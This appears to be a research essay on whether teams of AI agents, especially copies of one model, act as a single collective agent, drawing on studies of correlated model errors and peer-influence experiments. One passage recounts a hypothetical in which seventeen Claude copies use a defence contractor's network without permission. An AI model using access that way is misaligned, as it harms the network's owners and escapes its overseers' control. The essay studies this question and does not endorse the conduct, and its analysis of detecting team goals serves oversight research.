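The framework also allows for groups that behave only approximately like one agent. To illustrate this, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in all. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen of country c scores the result by the formula

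a·q − b·q² − d·Q²

where q is the country's own pollution, Q is the world total, and a, b and d vary from citizen to citizen. Citizens thus get some benefit from local pollution, with diminishing returns, and all suffer from the global total.

The researchers then lowered citizens' liking for pollution (the number a) by various amounts, as taxes or advocacy might. For each change, they computed the resulting equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own actions. They tried to reproduce these results with a simpler model in which each country is one agent with a formula of the same kind. They trained a neural network on 1,000 such changes to translate citizens' preferences into their country's, and tested it on 500 others. The baseline always predicted the equilibrium from before the change.

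They compared three voting rules. Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) voting, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country picks the level that maximises its citizens' total utility. Under median voting, the country picks the middle vote. Under the random dictator rule, a randomly chosen citizen decides for each country.

| Voting rule | Error of single-agent model | Error of baseline | Difference |
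|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The VCG result follows from the algebra, because adding formulas of this kind gives another formula of the same kind. A VCG country is therefore exactly an agent of the assumed type, and the remaining error comes from the fitting. Median voting is more interesting because nothing guaranteed that the single-agent model would work there.

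The lottery caused the failure in the last row. The neural network's input is the citizens' preferences, which don't indicate whom the lottery will choose. The baseline lacks that information too, so both errors are large. The row therefore doesn't show that dictators fail to produce collective agents, or that the framework can screen out orchestrators.

A permanent dictator is a different case. Jørgensen and colleagues did not simulate one, but their equations show that the single-agent model would fit perfectly, because the country's formula would be the dictator's own and the translation would pick out that citizen. Most orchestrators in agent teams resemble the permanent dictator, since the same one stays in charge for the whole task.

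Copies would pass just as easily. Suppose all citizens have the same preferences, and every tax changes them all by the same amount. Maximising total utility, taking the middle vote and holding the lottery would then all lead to the same level of pollution. The single-agent model would be exact under all three rules, including the one where it was inaccurate before.

Even unrelated agents can fit a single-agent description. If ten agents work on unrelated tasks and each does as well as possible, together they maximise the sum of their scores, so a model of a single agent maximising that sum predicts their behaviour perfectly. A good fit therefore shows that the single-agent description works, but gives little evidence of why.

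Changing one member at a time gives more information. If one citizen in a country of 200 becomes slightly less fond of pollution, the country's pollution barely moves under VCG, because that citizen contributes one two-hundredth of the total. Under a permanent dictator with average preferences, the same change in the dictator moves pollution 200 times as far, and changing anyone else has no effect. The equivalent for an agent team would be to rewrite one agent's instructions and see how much the team's output shifts.

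### One set of weights, many policies

Both frameworks suppose that an investigator can change each mechanism separately. Kenton and colleagues test whether one variable affects another by changing the first, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether the second responds. With copies, an investigator can rewrite instructions, but changing the weights of just one copy is harder. If ten copies get their policies from one set of weights, retraining the base model changes all ten at once, so an investigator can't use it to change one copy while holding the other nine fixed.

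Retraining a shared base model can make a team of copies look like a group agent. Suppose ten copies pick option B because B has always worked. The world changes so that A works instead, the developer retrains the model on new data, and all ten copies start to pick A. The team has changed its policy because its actions now have different effects, as the definition in *Discovering Agents* requires. But the adaptation took place during training and did not require a team. Under that definition, the training process is the agent. If the developer had not retrained the model and had told only one copy about the change, that copy might have switched to A, but the other nine would have had no reason to.

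An investigator can avoid the problem by running one member on a different base model, but then that member is no longer a copy.

Jørgensen and colleagues leave the case of mechanisms that are not independent to future work. Proposition 16 also uses the term "independent mechanisms", but in the narrower sense of policies that never change, so it can apply to copies. Their only remark about copies themselves is that different notions of rationality may matter when an agent interacts with copies of itself. The most developed formal account of collective agency therefore has no settled way yet to represent the most common kind of agent team.

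### If the ruler is the agent

All this treats an orchestrator as something to rule out, but one could reply that an orchestrator can be a source of real unity. When a general commands an army, the general's plan is the army's plan, and few people would call the army's unity an illusion.

The reply has some support in the literature on group agency. As Jørgensen and colleagues summarise it, List and Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011) counts a group as an agent if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process them. A team with an orchestrator can meet these conditions because the orchestrator meets them on its behalf. But List and Pettit also argue that treating a group as an agent can explain things that a list of its members' attitudes cannot, because what a group concludes depends on how it combines its members' views. Part of their case is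 an impossibility theorem about the conditions that a consistent group has to give up. If one member permanently dictates the group's conclusions, as a general might dictate an army's plan, a description of that member already predicts whatever a description of the group would.

For some purposes, unity imposed from the top is good enough. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, want courts to be able to penalise AI agents directly, which requires stable targets with coherent goals. They propose a new kind of company, owned by humans and run by AIs. An AI manager holds a digital certificate, without which nobody can act in the company's name, and passes limited permissions to subordinate AIs. They expect badly organised companies to run out of money, and the surviving ones to pursue roughly what their managers want. The design is meant to create unity from the top, and a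 judge who wants to deter the company doesn't need to know whether the subordinates share its aims.

Someone who has to stop a harmful team needs to know whether all its unity comes from the orchestrator or the team has a goal of its own. The two views make different predictions when members have different information. If one worker learns that the team's plan will fail and the news doesn't reach the orchestrator, a team unified only by the orchestrator will carry on with the plan. In a team with its own goal, the worker's news should be able to change what other members do without going through the orchestrator. Giving the workers conflicting tasks also helps distinguish the two, because a team unified only by the orchestrator will still produce whatever the orchestrator wants from the workers' reports, though perhaps less well.

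### If the weights are the agent

The corresponding claim about copies is that an AI is its model, so ten copies of a model are one agent doing ten things, much as one company can have ten shops.

Arbel and colleagues imagine a future Claude that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up someone's home internet connection. Together with agents based on other models, the Claudes end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. They could be counted as one agent, because they started out identical, or as eighteen, because each has its own task and memory. Arbel and colleagues would count agents by their goals. They point out that a model, an instance or a conversation is not a reliable guide to these, since a cluster of AIs may share all its goals, have competing ones, or have a mix of both.

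The philosopher David Chalmers also rejects the idea that an AI is identical to its weights. His *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* describes the AI that a user talks to as a "quasi-agent", a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. It has quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, states that one can infer from a system's behaviour without deciding whether they are real beliefs and desires. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports his argument that the user can't be talking to the model, partly because the model doesn't change over time, while the AI in a conversation does.

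Several computers around the world may handle parts of one conversation, so the entity doesn't have to be a particular machine. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* recounts Chalmers's comparison with an online shopping cart, which is real and holds someone's shopping even though it has no single machine to itself.

On this account, ten copies with separate contexts are ten quasi-agents. Not everyone agrees. *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI* describes the opposing "base model view" and relates it to the philosopher Jonathan Birch's "shoggoth hypothesis", that a single persisting conscious subject underlies all the characters a model plays. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, thinks the search for the AI's physical location is fruitless.

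Birch's hypothesis is about consciousness, and could be true even if the copies had no common goal. As a claim about agency, the base model view fits the copies' behavior well when they receive the same prompt and badly when they don't. It correctly predicts shared habits, as when 18 agents in Anthropic's game project chose the same branch name. But if one copy learns a password, the others can't use it until something passes it on. When Anthropic gave three copies of one model incompatible jobs on the same program, they fought over it. A defender could say that one agent was in conflict with itself, as people sometimes are, but a person in that state has access to both sides of the argument.

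Some services switch between models in the middle of a conversation. Chalmers holds that the same individual continues, because the new model takes over the old one's context, but *Where is the Mind?* argues that each model's part in the conversation is a separate individual. This disagreement matters for replacement tests.

Suppose an investigator replaces the orchestrator's base model but leaves its notes and message history in place, and the team keeps pursuing the same goal. The goal may have survived because it belongs to the team, or because the new model read about it in the notes. On Chalmers's view, the orchestrator itself has survived the change of model. Whether or not that view is right, investigators need to test the effects of the weights and the notes separately.

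### If the copies make one choice

One defence of treating copies as a single agent comes from decision theory. Two copies with identical inputs will make the same choice if no randomness is involved, so each can infer that the other will choose the same option. Advocates of functional decision theory hold that an agent should choose as if it were determining the output of every copy of its reasoning. On this view, the copies make one choice that occurs in several places.

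Jørgensen and colleagues have an example that shows what this could add. Two agents share a utility function, and each picks 0 or 1. They score 1 point if both pick 0, 2 points if both pick 1, and nothing if they differ. If each simply gives its best response to the other, they can get stuck at 0, because switching alone would cost them their point. A single agent in control of both choices would always pick 1 twice. So these agents do not form a collective agent, although they want exactly the same thing. (Ten strangers with unrelated tasks did better by this test.)

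The result changes if each agent assumes that the other will adapt to its choice. Both then pick 1, and the pair counts as a collective agent. Copies that expect to act alike would also pick 1, because they would compare only two outcomes, both picking 0 and both picking 1, and the second is better. In this game, sharing a model could therefore turn two agents into one, if the copies actually reason this way.

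It works less well when success requires the copies to do different things. In a version of the game where they score 2 points if their choices differ, 1 if both pick 0, and nothing if both pick 1, identical copies that can't randomise get at most 1 point. If they can randomise independently, their best strategy is for each to pick 1 with probability 1/3, which averages 4/3 points. A single agent controlling both choices gets 2. Carlini's sixteen copies were in a similar position when they all fixed the same bug.

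A defender of the single-choice view can answer this by labeling the copies "1" and "2" and letting them choose a rule that covers both labels, such as "copy 1 picks 0 and copy 2 picks 1". The copies then score the full 2 points without communicating. One choice can produce different actions, so different instructions alone don't refute the view, as long as the copies know about each other and want the same outcome. If their prompts give them different aims, they no longer face the same choice, and the argument gives no reason to expect a common goal.

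Different information is harder to accommodate. Suppose the right answer is A or B with equal probability, only copy 1 can see which, and the team succeeds only if both copies answer correctly. A single agent in control of both answers would succeed every time. Two copies that cannot communicate will succeed half the time, even if they reason identically, because copy 2's answer cannot depend on something it has not seen. One message from copy 1 would let them succeed every time. The agents in Abrahamsson and colleagues' shared-storage experiment faced much the same problem with their halves of a sum.

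## How alike copies of one model are when they have no contact

The ten unconnected copies in the earlier example often agreed because each was assumed to pick B with probability 0.9. Researchers have measured such tendencies in real models, mostly to find out whether asking a model many times gives a better answer than asking it once.

### The effective number of agents

Averaging many estimates helps because errors in opposite directions cancel. When errors are correlated, less of them cancels. Suppose that each of n agents has errors with variance σ², and that any two agents' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

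(nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²) / n² = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For m independent agents the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of agents, which is how many independent agents would carry as much information as the correlated group does:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0, the group counts as n independent agents, and if ρ is 1, it counts as one. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so a group whose errors correlate at 0.5 never counts as more than two independent agents. The formula is exact when every pair of agents has the same correlation, but *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) notes that it is an approximation when ρ is an average over unequal pairs.

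The correlation also depends on the set of questions. When the ten copies preferred B on half the questions and A on the other half, their answers correlated at 0.64, which gives an effective number of 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.64), or about 1.5 agents. But on any single question, each copy's pick is a separate draw, so the correlation is 0 and the copies count as ten agents, even though they are unanimous 35% of the time. The effective number therefore measures how much the copies' answers vary together from one question to the next, not how often they agree.

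### Thirty copies worth about one

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) applied this formula to Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that nobody can look up. Fifteen open-weight models, run in teams of 2 to 30 copies, gave 2.51 million answers to 529 questions. All members of a team received the same prompt, and none saw another's answer in the first round. The researchers measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of +1.

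They split each error into the model's overall bias, its usual further error on that question, and a remainder peculiar to one copy. The usual error on the question, which all copies share, accounted for a median of 90.6% of the variance. Two copies' errors therefore correlated at 0.906, and thirty copies were worth

30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906) = 30 / 27.3 ≈ 1.1

independent agents. Adding more copies would hardly help, because the limit of 1/0.906 is also about 1.1. In practice, averaging thirty answers reduced a single copy's error by a median of 1.7%. If the copies had been as likely to guess too high as too low on each question, it would have fallen by 74–79%.

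Making the copies' answers more random did little to reduce the error they shared. Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, from 0.4 to 1.0 in four of the models. The spread of answers within a team more than quadrupled, but the shared error shrank by only 3–4%.

These models had 3 to 72 billion parameters and ran with their reasoning modes off, so the exact figure may not carry over to the strongest current models. Results were similar on a different task. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same items ten times, and found that the ten ratings held only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The correlation did not appear to depend on a model's size or family, or on whether it reasoned by default.

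### Holding the common cause fixed

A correlation of 0.906 could easily pass for a sign of contact. The way to check is to condition on the common cause, which means holding it fixed and seeing whether the correlation survives. Here are invented errors for two copies on four questions:

| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Model's usual error | Remainder, copy 1 | Remainder, copy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | +2.1 | +1.9 | +2.0 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
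| Question 2 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −1.0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Question 3 | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Question 4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | −1.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The copies' errors correlate at more than 0.99. If we subtract the model's usual error on each question, what remains correlates at exactly 0, and one copy's answer no longer helps us predict the other's.

The real data behaved in the same way. Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted the mean error for each question and run, and the teammates' remainders then correlated at between −0.010 and +0.032, depending on the model. Independent copies should give a figure close to 0. (Strictly, it should be slightly negative, because each mean includes the two answers under comparison. With 117 answers per question in a full run, the expected correlation is about −0.009.)

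They also built artificial teams by picking answers at random from all of a model's answers to a question. The members of these teams cannot have influenced one another systematically. For teams of thirty, the real teams' typical error differed from the artificial teams' by a median of only 0.005 orders of magnitude.

The measured correlation depends heavily on what the investigator subtracts. The experiment used two versions of the prompt, and teammates in the same run got the same version. When the researchers subtracted only the question mean, and not the run mean, the remainders correlated at up to 0.65. Someone who did not know about the two prompts would probably have concluded that those copies had been in contact.

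Subtracting the team's own mean removes too much, because any influence that moved the whole team disappears along with the common cause. In a team of two, the remainders are always exact opposites, whatever the members said to each other. The mean for a run is safer because it covers several teams.

### What coupling would have shown

Suppose each copy forms its own estimate and then moves it halfway towards copy 1's. After subtracting the model's usual error, copy 1's remaining error still correlates with each teammate's at about 0.71, and the other members' remaining errors correlate with each other at 0.5. Copies in different teams show no such correlation. Agents that deliberately avoid one another's answers would produce a negative correlation instead, so coupling can make the correlation either positive or negative.

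In two later rounds, Fortuna and Bertalanič let the copies see their teammates' answers, and the typical spread within teams of five fell by 93%. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five copies gave the same number on at least half of the questions. In a second set of runs, the spread fell from 0.22 to 0.05 orders of magnitude when copies could see their teammates' answers but rose to 0.43 when they revised alone, so the copies did not converge simply because they reconsidered their answers.

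The shared error hardly changed, with a median change of −0.9%, so contact made the copies agree more without making them much more accurate. An investigator who looked only at the correlation across questions could easily have missed the increase in agreement, because that correlation was already 0.906 before contact.

### Common causes that are easy to miss

The prompt versions are one hidden common cause, and Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, gives two more, a shared random seed (the number that starts the sampler's random draws) and a shared set of worked examples. Ali had small models answer the same benchmarks 30 to 100 times and tested whether particular questions tended to be right or wrong together. This pattern appeared in all three runs where the questions in a pass shared a seed or a set of worked examples, and in none of the 12 runs where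 every answer had its own seed.

A shared seed gives every question the same random draws. If a draw favours the letter "B" at one step, it favours "B" in every question whose answer comes at that step. When the questions shared examples, Llama-3-8B copied the answer letters from those examples. Ali compared questions rather than agents, but the same mechanism should apply to a team. Ten copies with the same seed could all depart from the model's usual answer in the same direction without any contact.

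Ali's clean result for separate seeds doesn't rule out an influence on just a few questions. In simulations with enough questions, the test reliably detected a weak influence spread over all of them, but at least three quarters of the time it missed an influence confined to nine questions. A team that coordinated on only a few decisions might pass a test like this.

Question difficulty, measured by human disagreement, explained little of the correlation between models' errors in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). The study had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate logically. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, making the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. Kohli then sorted the sentence pairs into three levels of difficulty, based on how much 100 human annotators had disagreed about each, and shuffled every model's errors within each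 level, after which the errors correlated at only 0.06.

Most of the correlation thus remained unexplained, although the judges had never been in contact. They shared tendencies that have little to do with what people find hard. On items that all nine got wrong, about half of the confusions came from calling the sentences contradictory. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* suggests that asking models to rate an item's difficulty works no better, since those ratings removed at most 35% of the excess variance. The Fermi study could do better because it had about 350 answers from each model to each question, enough to measure the model's own tendency directly.

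### Metaphors and matching choices

Much of what agent teams produce is text with no correct answer to measure errors against. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They scored similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, while random pairs of responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

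Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that comparing responses to the same request with responses to different requests is too weak a test. Responses to different requests share no topic or format, so they are bound to look dissimilar. Responses that answered the same request with different ideas had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20–32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. The original same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of their similarity.

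Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 responses compared time to a river. Two responses picked at random would therefore both make this comparison about 65% of the time. The 18 agents in Anthropic's game project chose the same branch name, but nobody can say whether that match is surprising without knowing how often isolated copies pick that name.

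Copies can even succeed at a coordination task without contact. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They told the models to pick an option, to guess what another player would pick, or to coordinate with that player. In the main comparison, when told simply to pick, the models matched one another more often than people did. Their advantage narrowed under the other two instructions, and people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions. Models from the same family matched more often than models from different families.

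The "pick" condition matters most here because it mentioned no other player. The models' choices still matched, though they had no reason to coordinate. When they did try to coordinate, more reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, often reasoned at length and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list.

### How alike different base models are

A mixed team has less in common than a team of copies, but often only slightly less. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models only on questions that both got wrong, since two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Among 349 models on another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.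 More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. Different product names are evidently weak evidence that two models are independent, which matters when testing a team's unity by swapping its models.

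In the Fermi study, the errors of different models correlated at 0.59, so thirty different models would be equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones. Part of this correlation arose because the models shared a tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed that trend, the models' average errors on each question still correlated at 0.60–0.69.

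*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a higher figure, an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasting 568 events. I would not read much into this number, because each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), so the same outcome enters every model's error. Suppose half the events happen and two forecasters give unrelated random forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.2. The variance of the outcome is 0.25 and that of each forecast is 0.04, so their errors correlate at 0.25 / 0.29, or 0.86. It would be better to compare forecasts separately for events that happened and events that did not, which again conditions on a common cause.

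Current frontier models also share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. On the main benchmark, their errors correlated at 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. The errors of frontier models correlated with those of small open-weight models at only 0.07, so models that differ in capability may be more independent than models from different companies.

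Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to predict which models will fail together. They compressed pairs of responses from 38 models to measure how far apart the models' text was. If two texts compressed together take up little more space than one compressed alone, they share patterns and the distance between them is small. After correcting for how often each character appears, they compared these distances with shared wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks. Models whose text was further apart failed together less often, with a rank correlation of −0.216 after controlling for capability and similarity of meaning. The association was negative on all ten benchmarks, but it is too weak to establish that any particular pair is independent.

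### From pairs to whole teams

An average correlation between pairs does not determine how often a whole team agrees. Suppose three agents each err half the time and any two of them err independently. If all three are mutually independent, they all err in 1/8 of cases, but the same error rates and pairwise correlations allow any share from 0 to 1/4.

The usual way to fill this gap is to assume one common factor. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, give each model a hidden score

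Z = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξ

where U is shared by all the models and ξ is each model's own noise. A model errs when its score falls below a threshold. This is the common-cause diagram written as an equation, with no term for contact.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested this kind of one-factor model on 67 language models. All 67 failed together on 5.2% of the mathematics problems, while the one-factor model predicted 2.1%. Allowing each pair its own correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3%. The result rests on just 17 problems, but it suggests that when a team is more unanimous than its pairwise correlations predict, the reason may just be that the assumed common cause was too simple.

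A safer baseline comes from running copies of the team's own base model on the same task, with the same prompts but no contact. The prompts need to match because they can matter as much as the weights. The main panel in Hossain and colleagues had five small models, each with two prompt formats. The errors of one model under two formats were slightly less correlated than those of different models on one benchmark, but more correlated on another.

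If agents agree more than isolated copies of the same model do, that is evidence that they are coupled or that the control run left out some common cause. It is not yet evidence of a goal, since copies that had conferred on a Fermi problem would also agree more than isolated copies. A coordinated team that divides its work well will often agree less than isolated copies do.

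## Experiments that separate influence between agents from shared bias

To find out whether a team's extra agreement comes from contact between agents or from a common cause that the control run missed, an investigator can change one agent's message, keep everything else the same, and check whether the other agents' answers change. The shared habits that make agents alike would not by themselves cause such a change.

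### How a perturbation test works

An investigator could test the ten copies that each pick B with probability 0.9 by overwriting copy 1's answer with A. If the other nine cannot see the new answer, they still pick B 90% of the time. If they can see it and their rate falls to 70%, the new answer caused the drop. Because the copies' answers vary by chance, the investigator has to run both versions of the experiment many times and compare the rates.

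The experimenter has to choose the message at random so that the question can't affect it. If the experimenter instead waits until copy 1 picks A by itself, something in the question may have made A more attractive to the other nine copies too.

In a team with an orchestrator, the investigator can also hold the orchestrator's messages fixed. If changing one worker's report still affects the other workers, they influence one another directly.

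Models may also change their answers when asked again, so the test needs a control in which the agent is asked again without seeing a peer's answer. Suppose an agent gives a claim a 50% chance of being true and would drift to 60% if asked again. Instead, it reads a peer's estimate of 20% and answers 55%. That is 5 points further from the peer's estimate than its first answer was, but 5 points closer than the answer it would have given without the peer.

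### Yes and no on a grid

De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, put identical agents on a square grid, each in a state of yes (+1) or no (−1). At each step, one agent read the states of its four nearest neighbours and answered the question "What state would you like to have?" De Nobili then fitted this formula to the answers:

log-odds of "yes" = 2(h + Jk)

Here k is the sum of the four neighbours' states, from −4 (all no) to +4 (all yes). The coupling J is how strongly the neighbours sway the agent. The bias h is the agent's leaning when its neighbours are evenly split.

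Llama 3.1 8B had the strongest coupling of the three models, with J of about 0.35 at the lowest temperature, but its h was about 2.8. The formula gives these chances of a "yes", with and without the bias:

| Neighbours saying yes | J = 0.35, h = 0 | J = 0.35, h = 2.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7% | 94.3% |
| Two | 50% | 99.6% |
| All four | 94.3% | 99.98% |

Such an agent would usually follow its neighbours if they all agreed and it had no bias, but the bias makes it say yes 94% of the time even when all four neighbours say no. Nearly all the agents in a grid like this would say yes whether or not they could see each other.

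Bias also outweighed coupling in the other two models. For Mistral 7B, J was between 0.1 and 0.2, with large uncertainty, while h started at about 1.3 and stayed substantial at every temperature tested. For Phi-4-mini, J was close to zero throughout. De Nobili calls this "consensus by shared preference".

As a control, De Nobili swapped the words "yes" and "no" in half the runs, both in the prompts and when recording the replies. Agents that simply prefer the word "yes" should then fill the grid with the opposite state. Phi-4-mini and Llama roughly did this, with average states of about 0.65 and 0.8 in the normal runs and about −0.65 and −0.8 in the swapped ones. Mistral's averages were about 1.0 and −0.5. A preference for one word should produce averages of equal size and opposite sign, so the swap probably changed something else for Mistral, perhaps the order of the words in the prompt.

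A strong bias makes dissenting neighbourhoods rare, which weakens the estimates of J. De Nobili had to combine Mistral's data from neighbouring temperatures to get enough of them. The fit also adds half a count to each outcome to avoid infinite log-odds. An agent that always says yes therefore gets log-odds of ln(2n + 1) for a neighbourhood that occurs in n updates, so common neighbourhoods get higher log-odds than rare ones. Since the common neighbourhoods are mostly "yes", this can create a small apparent coupling where none exists. Writing the rare neighbourhoods directly into prompts would solve both problems.

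### A collective transition with no coupling

Phi-4-mini's results would have misled anyone who looked only at the grid as a whole. Physicists use a similar grid, the Ising model, to describe magnets whose atoms tend to line up with their neighbours. At a critical temperature, large regions flip together, and the overall magnetisation fluctuates strongly. De Nobili measured such fluctuations by

χ = (N/T) × (⟨m²⟩ − ⟨|m|⟩²)

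where N is the number of agents, T the temperature, m the grid's average state, and the angle brackets mean averages over time and over runs. In the Ising model, the peak of χ grows as L^1.75, where L is the length of the grid's side. Phi-4-mini's exponent was 1.75 ± 0.13, which matches a true collective transition. Llama's was 1.02 and Mistral's 2.01.

But an Ising transition needs coupling of about 0.44 at the critical point, and Phi-4-mini had almost none. De Nobili concludes that the match is a coincidence, caused by the model's bias fading very quickly as the temperature rose.

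Rejecting the transition seems right, but the explanation is incomplete. If agents don't influence one another, the variance of their average shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The formula multiplies this variance by N, which cancels the decrease, so the peak should not grow with the size of the grid, however quickly the bias fades.

Averaging over the normal and swapped runs can make χ grow even if the agents don't influence one another. For Mistral, |m| was about 1.0 in one half of the runs and 0.5 in the other, which gives a variance of 0.0625. If that gap holds on a grid of 35 × 35 agents at a temperature of 1, χ is about 1,225 × 0.0625, or 77, close to the reported peak of about 80. It also grows as L², in line with Mistral's exponent.

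Phi-4-mini's two halves looked more alike, so the source of its exponent is less clear. The agents may have responded to something that J does not capture, such as the order of the neighbours in the prompt. One could repeat the runs with random neighbour lists unrelated to the grid. If the exponent stayed at 1.75, contact could not have produced it.

### Strong bias alongside strong influence

De Nobili's agents had no task and no reason to match their neighbours. All three models were small, and early trials with other prompts greatly changed the balance between J and h. The results therefore don't establish that copies generally ignore one another.

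*Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen et al., 2026) found strong influence in a more natural setting. Seven open-weight models labelled texts, for example as sarcastic or literal, and explained their choices. Each model then reconsidered its label after reading a dissenting peer's label and explanation. The influence score is the increase in the probability of choosing the peer's label, from 0 for no change to 1 for complete conversion. It exceeded 0.5 in most pairings. Labels hardly ever changed when the peer agreed, which suggests that the models were not switching just because they were asked twice.

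Gemma 27B almost always gave the same sarcasm label when asked ten times, but its average influence score on that task was 0.89. In De Nobili's terms, an agent can have a large h and still respond strongly to a good argument. A ratio of h to J measured with one prompt may therefore not apply to another prompt.

Sharing a base model could make agents either easier or harder to sway. Laustsen and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was less susceptible to other models than to copies of itself, with scores 17–79% lower depending on the task. Llama 70B was more susceptible to other models, with scores 13–27% higher. The researchers could test copies only on texts where the model sometimes changed its label, because copies that always agree never give each other a dissenting opinion.

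In many pairs, influence was also stronger in one direction, and it depended more on the model receiving the message than on the one sending it. So if agent 1 sways agent 2 but not the reverse, the reason may be that agent 2 runs on a more easily influenced model rather than that agent 1 is in command.

*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) measures the effects of a peer's answer and its reasoning separately. The answer alone shifted the receiving model's decision by 0.59 logits (units of log-odds), and the reasoning alone by 1.31. If an agent were evenly split between two answers, those shifts would raise its chance of adopting the peer's answer from 50% to about 64% and 79%, respectively. Presenting the same text as the receiver's own had a much larger effect than moving it to another place in the prompt.

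Researchers disagree about whether agents ever move away from their peers. Laustsen and colleagues found this "backfiring" in about 7–15% of exchanges, depending on the task. Qwen 72B backfired strongly against Llama 70B, scoring −0.58, but the score shrank to −0.03 when the prompt left out Qwen's own earlier answer. Much of the apparent reaction against the peer probably came from Qwen keeping to its earlier answer when the prompt included it.

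*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) reports that 5–24% of updates in eight small models moved away from the peer's estimate. These figures compare an agent's new estimate with its old one, so some of the movement may be drift, as in the earlier example of an agent that moves from 50% to 55%. Dhayalkar used controls without a peer for a related measure, how often an agent moves outside the range between its own estimate and the peer's. Llama 8B did this in 41.4% of cases, but it moved against the direction of its drift without a peer in only 3.7%.

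A bias toward saying yes can also produce influence. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) uses a version of the naming game in which an agent hears a word and answers yes or no. If it says yes to a word it doesn't know, it discards its own words and adopts the new one, so an agent that always says yes would copy everyone it meets. On De Nobili's grid, the same habit would make an agent ignore the others.

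### The coupling gain

To measure coupling, Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, showed an agent a neighbour's opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, varied that opinion across the scale, and recorded the agent's updated opinion each time. The coupling gain is the slope of the line relating the agent's updated opinion to the neighbour's opinion. A gain of 0 means that the agent ignores its neighbour, and a gain of 1 means that it moves one point for every point the neighbour moves.

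| Model | Coupling gain | Shift when the neighbour moves from 20 to 70 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 | 21.5 points |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0.28 | 14 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | 12.5 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 7.5 points |

These were frontier models at the time, and all five showed some coupling. None moved away from a hostile neighbour when it started with a strong opinion.

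Yang also replaced the neighbour's opinion with a number that did not come from anyone. DeepSeek's gain was 0.47 with a neighbour and 0.50 with the bare number, and Claude's was 0.11 and 0.09. So the agents seem to have treated the neighbour's opinion mostly as another piece of information. This coupling is real, but it doesn't require an agent to recognise a teammate or share an aim with one.

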